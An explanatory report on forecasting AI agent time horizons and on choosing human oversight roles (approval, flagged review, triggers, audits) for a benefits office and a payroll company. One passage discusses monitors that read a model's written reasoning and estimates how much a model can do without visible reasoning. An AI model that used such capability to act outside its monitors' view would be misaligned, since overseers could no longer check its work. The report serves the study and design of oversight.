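Estimates of D differ a good deal. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave personal estimates of 4 and 4.5 months, and Faisal reported 3.6 months from the November data.

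| Doubling time | Source | Growth in two years | Horizon when the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, January 2026 | About 300 times | About six working years |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, on the November update | About 100 times | About two working years |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo and colleagues | 64 times | About 15 months |
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 11 times | 11 weeks |

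After two years, the fastest and slowest growth estimates lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about 27, although both estimates come from METR's measurements. An error in today's horizon matters much less. If the true value were 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, agents whose horizon doubled every four months would reach the estimated value in under five months. The company should therefore worry more about how fast the horizon grows than about its exact value today.

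These rates may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, but that METR had changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident.

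### From a 50% success rate to a 99% success rate

A payroll agent that fails half the time needs a person to check its work, so the company wants to know the agent's time horizon at a much higher success rate. METR publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model that could fill the gap. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at every moment. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

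P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 12 hours, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 3.9 hours, and a 99% chance on one that takes about 10 minutes.

This model does not fit METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 well. On the original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes. The fit is closer for Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. The model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, and Naam gives it as four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

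The fit is probably poor because agents do not fail at random moments. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures cluster in certain kinds of task, the payroll company can look for those kinds in testing and give them to engineers. But it cannot count on a second attempt by the same agent to fix a failure.

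The shape of the curve relating success rate to task length can determine whether an oversight role is still worth having. Under Ord's model, software with a 12-hour horizon would stay below the benefits office's break-even error rate of about 1.8% on claims that take a caseworker up to 19 minutes. If the software instead followed the kind of curve METR uses, with the same slope as Opus 4.5, that limit would be less than a minute. The office therefore has to measure the software's error rate on its own claims, because it cannot derive the rate from a published horizon.

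### Benchmarks and real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks that company staff do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of a few hours for OpenAI's research, compared with about a week for METR's tasks.

Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people count hours, since an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times longer. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague requests and faulty tools.

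The same data show rapid improvement. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at that low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that the task length they could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. METR expects task length at high success rates to follow a trend similar to the one at 50% success. If Naam's data are the better guide, roles that exist because the machine must rarely fail will last longer than the 50% trend suggests.

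### Radiologists, driverless cars and mathematics medals

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that radiologists' average income was about 48% higher than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported that year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

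His forecast was wrong mainly about how a capability would affect a job. Software came to match specialists on some narrow scan-reading tasks, but radiologists also choose and supervise scans, advise other doctors and talk to patients. A hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists, who take years to train.

Companies that promised driverless cars by a certain date underestimated how long it would take to make them reliable. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Ford planned to have large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021. None of this happened on time. A car that can handle most journeys is still far from handling nearly all of them. Waymo did open a driverless service to the public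 in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded it to other cities, but it made the problem easier by limiting where its cars could go.

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

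One forecast that bears directly on oversight was out of date within months. Some monitors check a model by reading its written reasoning, so it matters how much a model can do without writing any. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the 50% time horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test tasks.

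These cases are well known because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often forecasters are too early or too late. One plausible reason the cases differ is that a model can pass a test as soon as its developers have improved it, but a job changes only when someone has also dealt with the unusual cases, the legal requirements and the rest of the work. The benefits office should be ready for the software to improve sooner than expected, but should not assume that a caseworker's job will disappear at the same time.

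### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Current forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by more than 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

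| Forecaster | What the AI must be able to do | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Such AI arrives before 2100 (the panel's median chance is 80%) |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass several tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 | None |
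| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | Do AI research so well that a company would choose it over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |

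Differing definitions explain part of the spread. AI could surpass human researchers at AI research and still be a poor lawyer, and assembling the model car requires skilful robots. But definitions cannot explain the widest gap. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform top experts at virtually everything about two decades before the institute expects it to outperform 90th-percentile professionals, even though the first is harder. The gap is wider still because the institute's median of 2050 assumes that AI reaches this level before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the median implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

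The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he lowered the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

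The November revision had more to do with METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, and Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI itself is speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, run less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They mainly suspect a fault in their model. Some of the surprise could also be measurement error, given how uncertain METR's estimate is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

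A forecast's usefulness also depends on what it measures. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Naam calculates that the same scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right if companies gain a lot from agents that still need frequent help. The benefits office should give Naam's comparison more weight, because it wants to know whether the software can finish a job without a caseworker.

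Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when progress takes longer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people giving the most urgent warnings belong to a small circle, and that METR's report was their most influential new evidence. A designer should therefore not treat their forecasts as independent evidence.

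### A range, a review date and an order of tasks

Forecasts this far apart can still help the payroll company plan. Suppose it requires agents to succeed 99% of the time before engineers stop approving their work. In its own tests, agents meet this standard on tasks of up to 15 minutes. Moving a customer's records to a new system takes an engineer four hours. If the task length agents can handle at that success rate is now H and doubles every D months, the wait until they can handle a task of length T is D × log₂(T/H) months. Four hours is 16 times 15 minutes, so the length must double four times. That takes about 12 months with a doubling time of 89 days, 16 months with four months, and 28 months with seven.

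The company should therefore plan for the agents to become ready for the four-hour job at any time from the middle of its two-year contract to some months after it ends. The contract should let the company remove the approvers without assuming that it will. None of the forecasts suggests that the agents will be ready in less than about 12 months, so the company can schedule its next review, with a full test, for then, and bring it forward if the supplier replaces the model.

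At the review, the company replaces the forecast with a measurement. If the agents now meet the standard on 30-minute tasks, their reliable task length has doubled in a year, and at that pace they would take another three years to reach four hours. The company could then train new approvers with some confidence that it will need them.

Forecasts also give some indication of which tasks will change first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. Models have lagged on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff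 found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The benefits office will probably be able to automate calculating an entitlement from agreed facts before it can automate deciding whether to believe a claimant without papers. "Programming first" is too crude a rule for the payroll company, because OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

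The high figure for monitoring suggests that machines may take over some of a supervisor's monitoring before they take over the work itself. But a 79% success rate would still be far too low for anyone relying on the monitor to catch a fault that could wipe out payroll records.

### What the forecasts leave out

Benchmarks exclude much of what makes a workplace difficult. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and nobody has published a horizon for housing claims.

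A time horizon also counts every failure equally, whether an agent leaves a report unfinished or deletes a customer's records. Two offices that agree on every forecast could still need different oversight roles because an agent's mistakes would have different consequences in each.

Capability forecasts do not cover adoption. Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a benefits office could take longer to adopt better software than developers take to produce it.

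Capability forecasts also leave out the overseer's ability. Suppose an engineer can review an agent's work in a tenth of the time it would have taken her to do it, so she needs half a day to review a task of one working week. If the agent's 50% horizon is one working week now and doubles every four months, a task at the horizon would be 64 times longer after two years, and reviewing it would take her more than six weeks. The agent would fail about half of such tasks, and she would have to find out which ones.

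## Choosing oversight roles before the disagreement is settled

The benefits office has to sign its contract before anyone knows whether the software will get 5% of claims wrong or 0.5%. It can still look for an arrangement that works tolerably well at either error rate, and keep enough skilled staff to change the arrangement later.

### Three designs and their regrets

So far the office has compared approving every claim with reviewing none. In a third design, the software flags a fifth of the claims for a caseworker and decides the rest itself. Suppose the flagged fifth contains 60% of the errors and the costs stay the same. If the software errs on 5% of claims, the caseworker catches 60% of the errors she sees, which prevents 1.80 units of loss per claim across the whole caseload. Her wrong overrides and her time each subtract about 0.10, leaving a net gain of 1.60 units per claim.

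| Design | Value at 5% errors | Value at 0.5% errors | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every claim | +1.93 | −0.90 | +0.52 | 0.90 |
| Review the flagged fifth | +1.60 | −0.10 | +0.75 | 0.33 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |

A design's regret is how much worse it does than the best design would have done in the same circumstances. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule that needs no probabilities. Flagged review is the best choice under that rule, and it also has the best average result if the two error rates are equally likely.

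The office's managers can choose a design without agreeing on the odds. Flagged review has the best average whenever the chance of the higher error rate is between about 6% and 71%, so a manager who puts it at 10% and one who puts it at 70% should choose the same design. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) recommends seeking agreement on a decision rather than on the assumptions behind it.

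His example is a study of climate policy. Its economic model could reproduce the previous fifty years under 1,611 sets of assumptions, but the resulting predictions of mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. A carbon tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise a tax combined with subsidies did best, and the combination lost relatively little where the tax alone was better. Flagged review is attractive because it, too, loses relatively little where it is the wrong choice.

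A weakness of Savage's rule is that one extreme possibility can decide the result. Suppose a manager considers a third possible version of the software, which errs on 20% of claims. With that version, approving everything would be worth about 11.0 units a claim and flagged review about 7.1. The largest regret from flagged review would rise to about 4.0, and the rule would select full approval, even if nobody thought this version likely. The climate study looked for low regret over a wide range of futures, which makes a single extreme case less decisive, but someone still has to choose the range.

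A bigger danger is that the flagging does not work. If the flagged fifth contained only a fifth of the errors, as it would if the software picked claims at random, flagged review would be worth +0.39 at the higher error rate and −0.18 at the lower. Its average would fall to 0.10 and its largest regret would rise to 1.54, making full approval better on both measures. Flagged review beats full approval on both only if the flagged fifth contains at least 46% of the errors. The office can check this only by auditing claims that the software did not flag, and it must repeat the audit when the supplier replaces the model.

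Even good flagging leaves some claimants unprotected. At 20,000 claims a year and a 5% error rate, 400 wrong decisions a year would go out without a caseworker seeing them. These would include the cases in which the software gives a wrong answer with a high confidence score, perhaps including that of the woman who fled her home without her papers. An office that believes it owes people a human decision before refusing them would also have to flag every refusal.

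### When a dismissal cannot be undone

Now suppose the office has no usable flagging and, after seeing early results, puts the chance of the higher error rate at only 25%. Having people approve every claim would then lose an average of 0.19 units per claim, so the office seems to have good reason to dismiss its approvers.

The answer changes if the office cannot replace the approvers after dismissing them. Suppose the contract has two equal periods, and the office will know the true error rate by the end of the first. If it keeps the approvers, it loses 0.19 in the first period. In the second, it keeps them only if the error rate is high, which is worth 0.25 × 1.93, or 0.48 on average. The total is a gain of 0.29, compared with zero if the office dismisses them at once.

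Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this argument for projects that damage the environment, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later, but cannot restore. The value of keeping the choice open is

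option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the future benefits of the two choices and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is what the owner can expect if she learns the truth before choosing, and the second is what she can expect if she has to choose on averages. The difference is never negative. In the benefits office, the first term is 0.48 and the second is zero, because dismissing the approvers is better on average than keeping them. The office therefore pays 0.19 for an option worth 0.48. Fisher stresses that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so even a manager who cares only about averages should pay.

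The option also means the office should demand 81% confidence in the software before dismissing its approvers, up from 68%.

The OECD notes that the usual cost-benefit rule needs this correction only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together. If the office never audits its decisions, it learns nothing and keeps paying approvers for no reason. If it could easily rehire them, it should dismiss them now and bring them back if necessary, which would be worth 0.48 instead of 0.29. If staff agreements made it impossible to dismiss them in the second period, keeping them would lose 0.19 in each period.

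Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a hospital waits for complete proof before adopting a better diagnostic tool. The theory has exceptions, mainly where the choice is how much to do rather than whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not under all preferences about how to spread benefits over time.

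A small team would be better than either choice in this example if the office had the flagging from the first table. Reviewing the flagged fifth is worth 0.33 a claim in the first period, even with only a 25% chance of the higher error rate, and another 0.40 on average in the second. Keeping these reviewers costs the office little, and they could train others if the software turned out badly.

### Removing people in stages

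Staged removal applies this idea to tasks as well as staff. The benefits office might first let the software grant simple claims from tenants with regular wages, then claims from the self-employed, and leave refusals until last. Each stage has its own test, so a failure affects only part of the work.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how their organisations establish trust in AI. One was a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies. His customers wanted an operator to send the vehicle on a mission by pressing a button, then wait for it to return. He told them that engineers would have to break this down into roughly 250 parts and take each one seriously.

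He also described how the method failed when engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle, the $5 million vehicle went off course and triggered its emergency cut-off. The consultant concluded only that the engineers should not have skipped the tests, not that the autonomy was a mistake. Early success tempts people to skip tests, and it can also mislead those who do test, because the easiest work usually comes first.

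Before each stage, an organisation can have the human and the machine decide the same cases, with only the human's decisions taking effect. This measures the machine's errors without exposing anyone to them. The trial needs to last longer than errors take to appear. Bosch and colleagues found that trusting a system based on its results works when those results come quickly. A developer of airline crew-planning software saw the most value from AI in handling disruptions, where feedback arrives in seconds, and the least in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. A claimant's appeal may take months, so a six-week trial would end before the office heard about the machine's worst mistakes.

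Parallel running also cannot prove that very rare failures are rare enough. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that he aims for one failure per 100 million hours. By the rule of three used earlier for audits, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. He plans instead to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases. This is more practical, but people will be using the earlier releases before the evidence is complete.

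### Triggers and review dates

A trial settles what to do at one moment. To keep a role up to date, the office can decide in advance which later results will change it. *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) sets out a procedure for this. Planners identify the assumptions whose failure would ruin the plan, choose measurements that would reveal the failure, and set the level at which they will act. They prepare the response before they need it, including any engineering work, money and political support. If the plan's basic aims or assumptions no longer hold, they reassess the whole plan.

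Suppose the office has stopped reviewing claims because it believes the software errs on 0.5% of them. It audits 200 decisions every quarter and will bring back approvers if five or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 0.5%, each audit has about a 0.4% chance of raising a false alarm. An audit has a 97% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, but only a 37% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, so the office might take several quarters to notice the smaller rise. At the cost assumed earlier, the audits would take 4,000 units a year. If the rate jumped to 5% immediately after an audit, the office would process about 5,000 claims before the next one, and the lack of approvers would cost about 9,700 units over that period.

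The office could count complaints instead, which would be much cheaper. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, who worked on the Dutch flood protection programme, give criteria for judging a measurement in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (2018). Besides being possible to make, a measurement should be timely, reliable, convincing, and connected to the institutions that must respond. Complaints arrive late and give an uneven picture, but they might convince a minister who ignores audit reports, so the office could reasonably track both.

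Triggers for removing people need more care than triggers for bringing them back. Suppose the office uses the earlier test of 164 decisions without an error and draws a new sample every month until one passes. If the true error rate is exactly at the break-even point, each sample has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%. The office should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, or require a stricter result if it plans to keep trying.

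The most serious weakness of a trigger is that the people who set it may not obey it. Lempert acknowledges that the climate study did not examine how one legislature could ensure that later ones follow its plan. AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy, Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). A trigger is more likely to survive if it is written into a contract or law, but it will then also be harder to correct.

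On a fixed review date, the office asks whether the roles still make sense, even if no trigger has gone off, so the review can catch changes that nobody thought to measure. But review dates can slip, as when EASA delayed its decision on single-pilot cruising by three years and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI. A contract should therefore specify what happens if the date passes without a review, because if the approvers' posts lapse by default, a busy manager can abolish them by not holding one.

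### Practice and work at the level of the system

A trigger that brings back approvers is useless if nobody can do the job any more. The evidence on how fast people lose skill is weak, but regular practice is an easy precaution. Caseworkers could decide a random 5% of claims (1,000 a year) without the software, which would also let the office keep comparing their decisions with the software's.

Unlike practice in a simulator, practice on real claims can harm claimants. If caseworkers err on 10% of claims and the software on 0.5%, the practice would add about 95 wrong decisions a year. The office can avoid most of them by having the software check the caseworkers' decisions before they go out. It would also have to add planted or historical cases, because a random 5% of claims contains few of the unusual ones that caseworkers need to stay able to handle.

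Many of the people who no longer approve individual decisions could work on the whole system instead. They might set the share of claims that the software flags, choose which errors count as serious, or investigate patterns in the audits. This uses human time well if the software is good, since one correction can improve thousands of decisions, but mistakes spread just as widely. If a badly chosen setting cut the share of errors flagged from 60% to the 20% expected by chance, it would cost the office about 24,000 units a year at the higher error rate, more than any single approver could.

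System-level work may also reduce the supply of experts it depends on. Today's caseworkers can recognise a suspicious tenancy agreement because they have read hundreds of them, but their successors may never have decided a claim. Bosch and colleagues include the long-term supply of skilled people among the eight dimensions on which they compare organisations. They also propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation can safely give AI only as much authority as its testing, records and staff can support.

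### Who watches a self-driving car

Car companies have tried most of these roles in public. The standard scale of driving automation has six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, the car monitors the road, but the driver must take over when it signals. At level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and doesn't need a human to take over.

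Google gave up early on partly automated cars that need a driver ready to take over. In 2013 it let employees use its experimental cars and filmed them. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's sister company Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that the films showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. They found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company decided to develop only cars that would not need a driver's help. Nobody knew in 2013 whether such cars were possible, so Google was relying on a forecast, and it went without income from selling a simpler system in the meantime.

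Tesla chose to sell the simpler system and improve it while customers used it. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes, while the driver has to watch and remains responsible. This gives Tesla experience from far more roads than a taxi service covers, and lets customers use the technology before it can drive unsupervised. It also relies on drivers to supervise the system, which Google had decided not to trust them to do. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's older Autopilot system. The regulator had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and judged that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention had been too weak for what the system let them do.

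Professional supervisors can fail in the same way. Companies that test driverless cars usually start with a trained safety driver. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had previously reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. The investigators criticised Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as well as the driver's inattention.

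Waymo used safety drivers too, but as a temporary role that it removed one area at a time. In a confusing situation, its cars can now send a request to remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a path while the car does the driving. Remote assistance is much easier to do well than supervising from the driver's seat, because the car can stop or wait for an answer, while a safety driver may have only a second to prevent a crash.

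A remote role can still fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were dark. Some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Staffing based on average demand was too low for the day when the cars needed the most help. The benefits office could have the same problem if a change in the law made the software uncertain about thousands of claims in one week.

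Waymo reports that its driverless cars had travelled over 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they were in 82% fewer crashes involving injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

These are the company's own calculations, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind the previous set of figures has been peer reviewed. The counts of the worst crashes are small. Waymo's data to the end of March show 47 fewer serious crashes than expected for human drivers, which implies about 50 for human drivers and three for Waymo. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would have about three in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. Quartz also reports analysts' observation that the cars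 use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

Within those limits, the record is good evidence that a car can do without a driver in the seat. Keeping safety drivers until the fatality figures were conclusive would have been hard to justify, since far more people would have travelled with ordinary human drivers in the meantime. The record covers cars operating in a mapped area with remote staff, so it does not show how the software would perform without the mapped area and the staff.

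Waymo's comparison also doesn't show that Tesla's arrangement is worse, because its baseline is ordinary human drivers rather than drivers who supervise automation. Crash rates for supervised cars measure the driver and the software together, so a low rate could mean that the software seldom errs or that drivers catch its errors. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

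### What European law assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority.

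Article 14 does not generally require a human approver, so the benefits office could argue that reviewing only flagged cases, with a good procedure for stopping the system, meets the requirement. Reviewing nothing would be harder to defend, and European data-protection law separately restricts important decisions made entirely by machine. The main exception is for software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Laux, writing about the draft, found no stated reason for choosing two. He thought a second person might guard against bad motives, but that improving the judgement itself would take at least three.

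The law assumes that a person can understand what the system can and cannot do, which may be false of a new general-purpose model whose developers are still finding out. It also assumes that the power to override makes a system safer. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 that overseers should not interfere where this would increase the risk or harm performance, but the final text left that out. Laux points to aviation, where Airbus has let automation overrule some of a pilot's inputs while Boeing has let pilots overrule the automation. He thinks the Airbus approach is harder to reconcile with Article 14, but might be acceptable for some steps in a longer process.

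Article 14 also does not specify what evidence would justify moving from approval to supervision, or what fall in performance should reverse the move. It requires measures to suit the risk, which allows both changes, but developers and users have to work out the details. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards that would cover human oversight. That August, Laux reported that the 20 international AI standards already published gave no further guidance on making oversight effective. One of them did call for a qualified human to authorise the decisions of high-risk systems, which would keep a human as approver regardless of what the system could do.

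Delays to the European standards were among the Commission's reasons for proposing a later start. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed directly in the Act, including decisions by public authorities about essential benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An office in the European Union that signs a five-year contract now should therefore insist on the screens, logs and stop procedures from the start, because the law will require them before the contract ends.

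### Who decides that a trigger has been met

AI developers do have triggers, but theirs mostly respond to danger. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels for several kinds of severe risk. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

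In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls. *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification in September. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The trigger did change who could do what with the model. OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is sensible when a late response could be disastrous.

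OpenAI's trigger tightens controls when a model becomes more capable, while the benefits office's trigger relaxes review when the software becomes more reliable. The payroll company needs both kinds of trigger, because the same new model could make fewer mistakes in routine updates and also do far more damage with access to customers' systems. The company could reasonably stop approving each update and narrow the agents' permissions at the same time.

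Under the 2025 framework, a group of OpenAI employees assesses the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee oversees the process. These people know the model best, but they have the most to lose from a decision to delay it. Every organisation has some version of this conflict of interest. The benefits software's supplier wants the audits to find few errors. Caseworkers whose jobs depend on the result may want them to find many, and a manager with a tight budget may prefer not to audit at all.

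An engineer in the telecommunications industry told Bosch and colleagues that the AI that writes code and the AI that checks it should come from separate systems, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own work. The office could apply the same principle to its triggers by having an outside auditor draw the sample and count the errors, using definitions that the office and the supplier agreed on before the contract began. Laux suggests rotating auditors so that they do not become too close to a client, but he notes that frequent changes reduce competence, because a new auditor has to learn the system first.

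Wrongly going without approvers costs the benefits office about twice as much as wrongly keeping them, so restoring approvers should be easier than removing them. The office could restore them automatically after five errors in the quarterly sample, so that the auditor doesn't have to argue for it. Managers could reverse this later if they published their reasons. Removing approvers could require the agreement of the auditor, a manager and a claimants' representative, any of whom could ask for another sample.
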